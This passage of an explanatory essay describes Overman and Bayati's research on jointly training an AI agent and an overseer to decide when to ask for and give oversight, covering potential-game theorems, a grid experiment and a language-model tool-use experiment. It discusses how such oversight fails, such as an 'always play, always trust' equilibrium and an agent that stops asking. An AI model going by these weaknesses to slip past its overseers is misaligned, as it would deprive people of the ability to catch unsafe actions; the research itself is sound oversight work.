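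The players in these games had openly conflicting interests, and the games weren't reputation games. But they show that seeing everything is not enough when success depends on two people changing their behavior at the same time. An overseer who has to start overseeing just as her agent starts asking faces the same problem, although, unlike the players, she may share the agent's goals.

### Training both sides

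Overman and Bayati avoid the question of human psychology by training the overseer along with the agent. Their theory relies on *Markov potential games*, which have a single function for both players, called the potential. When either player changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's expected reward.

Overman and Bayati prove that in such a game, if an agent gains by switching from *ask* to *play* in some situation, the switch cannot make the human worse off. The proof assumes that the part of the human's reward not captured by the potential doesn't fall when the agent asks less. A second theorem applies when both players share a reward that penalises unsafe actions, asks and interventions. If any joint policy is completely safe, there is a safe joint policy that uses the least oversight, and under it neither player can reduce its penalty by changing its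 own behaviour without making the pair unsafe. A third theorem limits how much the original task suffers. If each correction loses at most ε in long-run value compared with following the original policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

None of these theorems guarantees that a pair will find the safe policy. *Always play, always trust* is also an equilibrium, as in the warehouse. Whether training avoids it depends on where the players start.

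In the grid experiment described earlier, where a pair learned to keep an agent out of lava, the simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, so she picked a safe move at random when she intervened. Asking and overseeing each lost 0.1 points, while an unsafe move lost 50.

Both players began by intervening about half the time, so the human would often have overseen when the agent asked, and the pair could discover that this combination worked. Violations fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of 32 attempts each, or up to 80,000 practice crossings. There were also no violations when only the agent was penalized for asking (by 0.05) and only the human for overseeing (by 0.5). In that case, the agent asked on about 40% of moves and the human oversaw on about 32%.

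### Two language models

The second experiment used everyday tasks in which an AI assistant operates software for someone. Overman and Bayati converted 144 scenarios from an existing safety benchmark into short games, using 114 for training and 30 for testing. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the assistant and the human, each with its own small set of trainable weights. At every step, the assistant chose "play" or "ask" and the simulated human chose "trust" or "oversee".

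In one scenario, a user wants the assistant to unlock the door for party guests invited by email. Most steps, such as searching the inbox, are safe. Two are risky, because the assistant could misread the guest list or leave guests with permanent access to the house. Letting the assistant choose the guest list alone has an 80% chance of losing 40 points, while asking and overseeing lose 3 points each. On average, intervening only at the two risky steps earns about 21 points, never intervening loses 32, and always intervening loses about 18.

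Over ten training runs, the average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4. The two models learned to intervene almost entirely where it mattered:

| | Start of training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at a risky step | About 85% | 99.4% |
| Overseer oversees at a risky step | About 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks at a safe step | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Overseer oversees at a safe step | 40–50% | 2.7% |

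Overman and Bayati measured reward here, but violations can be roughly estimated from the table. A risky step is protected only if the agent asks and the overseer oversees. If the agent and overseer initially chose independently, about 28% of risky steps were unprotected at first. An unprotected risky step usually had a 70% to 95% chance of causing a violation, so violations occurred at roughly a fifth to a quarter of risky steps. After training, at most 0.8% of risky steps were unprotected.

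The result depended heavily on the 85% starting point. The instructions told both models to intervene when an action was risky or the task unclear, so they already mostly did. At the guest-list step, asking is worth its 3 points if the overseer responds more than about one time in ten. If both models had begun by playing and trusting, the 10% of choices that training made at random would have produced oversight only about 5% of the time. Asking would still have looked like a waste, and the pair would probably have kept playing and trusting. Tong's overseer also starts below the one-in-ten threshold.

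### Training is not belief

The trained overseer was in one sense as myopic as Tong's, because the training method judged each choice only by the reward at that step. This did little to impair its learning because the penalty for a violation arrived immediately. Myopic learners can therefore learn to prevent harm if the harm shows immediately and something else, here the random choices and the initial instructions, makes them try the right combination.

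The trained overseer learned something quite different from what a Bayesian learns about a fixed agent. Tong's overseer keeps a probability that a particular robot is harmful, which the trained language model doesn't have. Training adjusted the model's weights until it responded well to descriptions of risky situations, while the agent it was paired with was also changing. This let it handle scenarios it had never seen, which a belief about one robot wouldn't allow. But it would be little help against an agent that stopped asking, because the model had learned when to answer requests, not how to judge who was making them.

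Both models were also given the same description of the situation, so the agent had no private knowledge and the overseer could recognise a risky step herself. In the warehouse, only the robot has information about the danger. Overseeing also always led to a safe result in the experiment. Training needed violations to learn from, which are acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse, and each tool-use run could involve up to 3,200 simulated tasks.

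Finally, the trained overseer never gets tired. In their summary of the paper for general readers, Overman and Bayati give human fatigue as a reason for the project, saying that people who are asked too often will stop giving useful responses. Their experiments represent this only as a fixed loss of points for each request, so the hundredth answer is as good as the first. The answers from Anthropic's testers, however, got worse.
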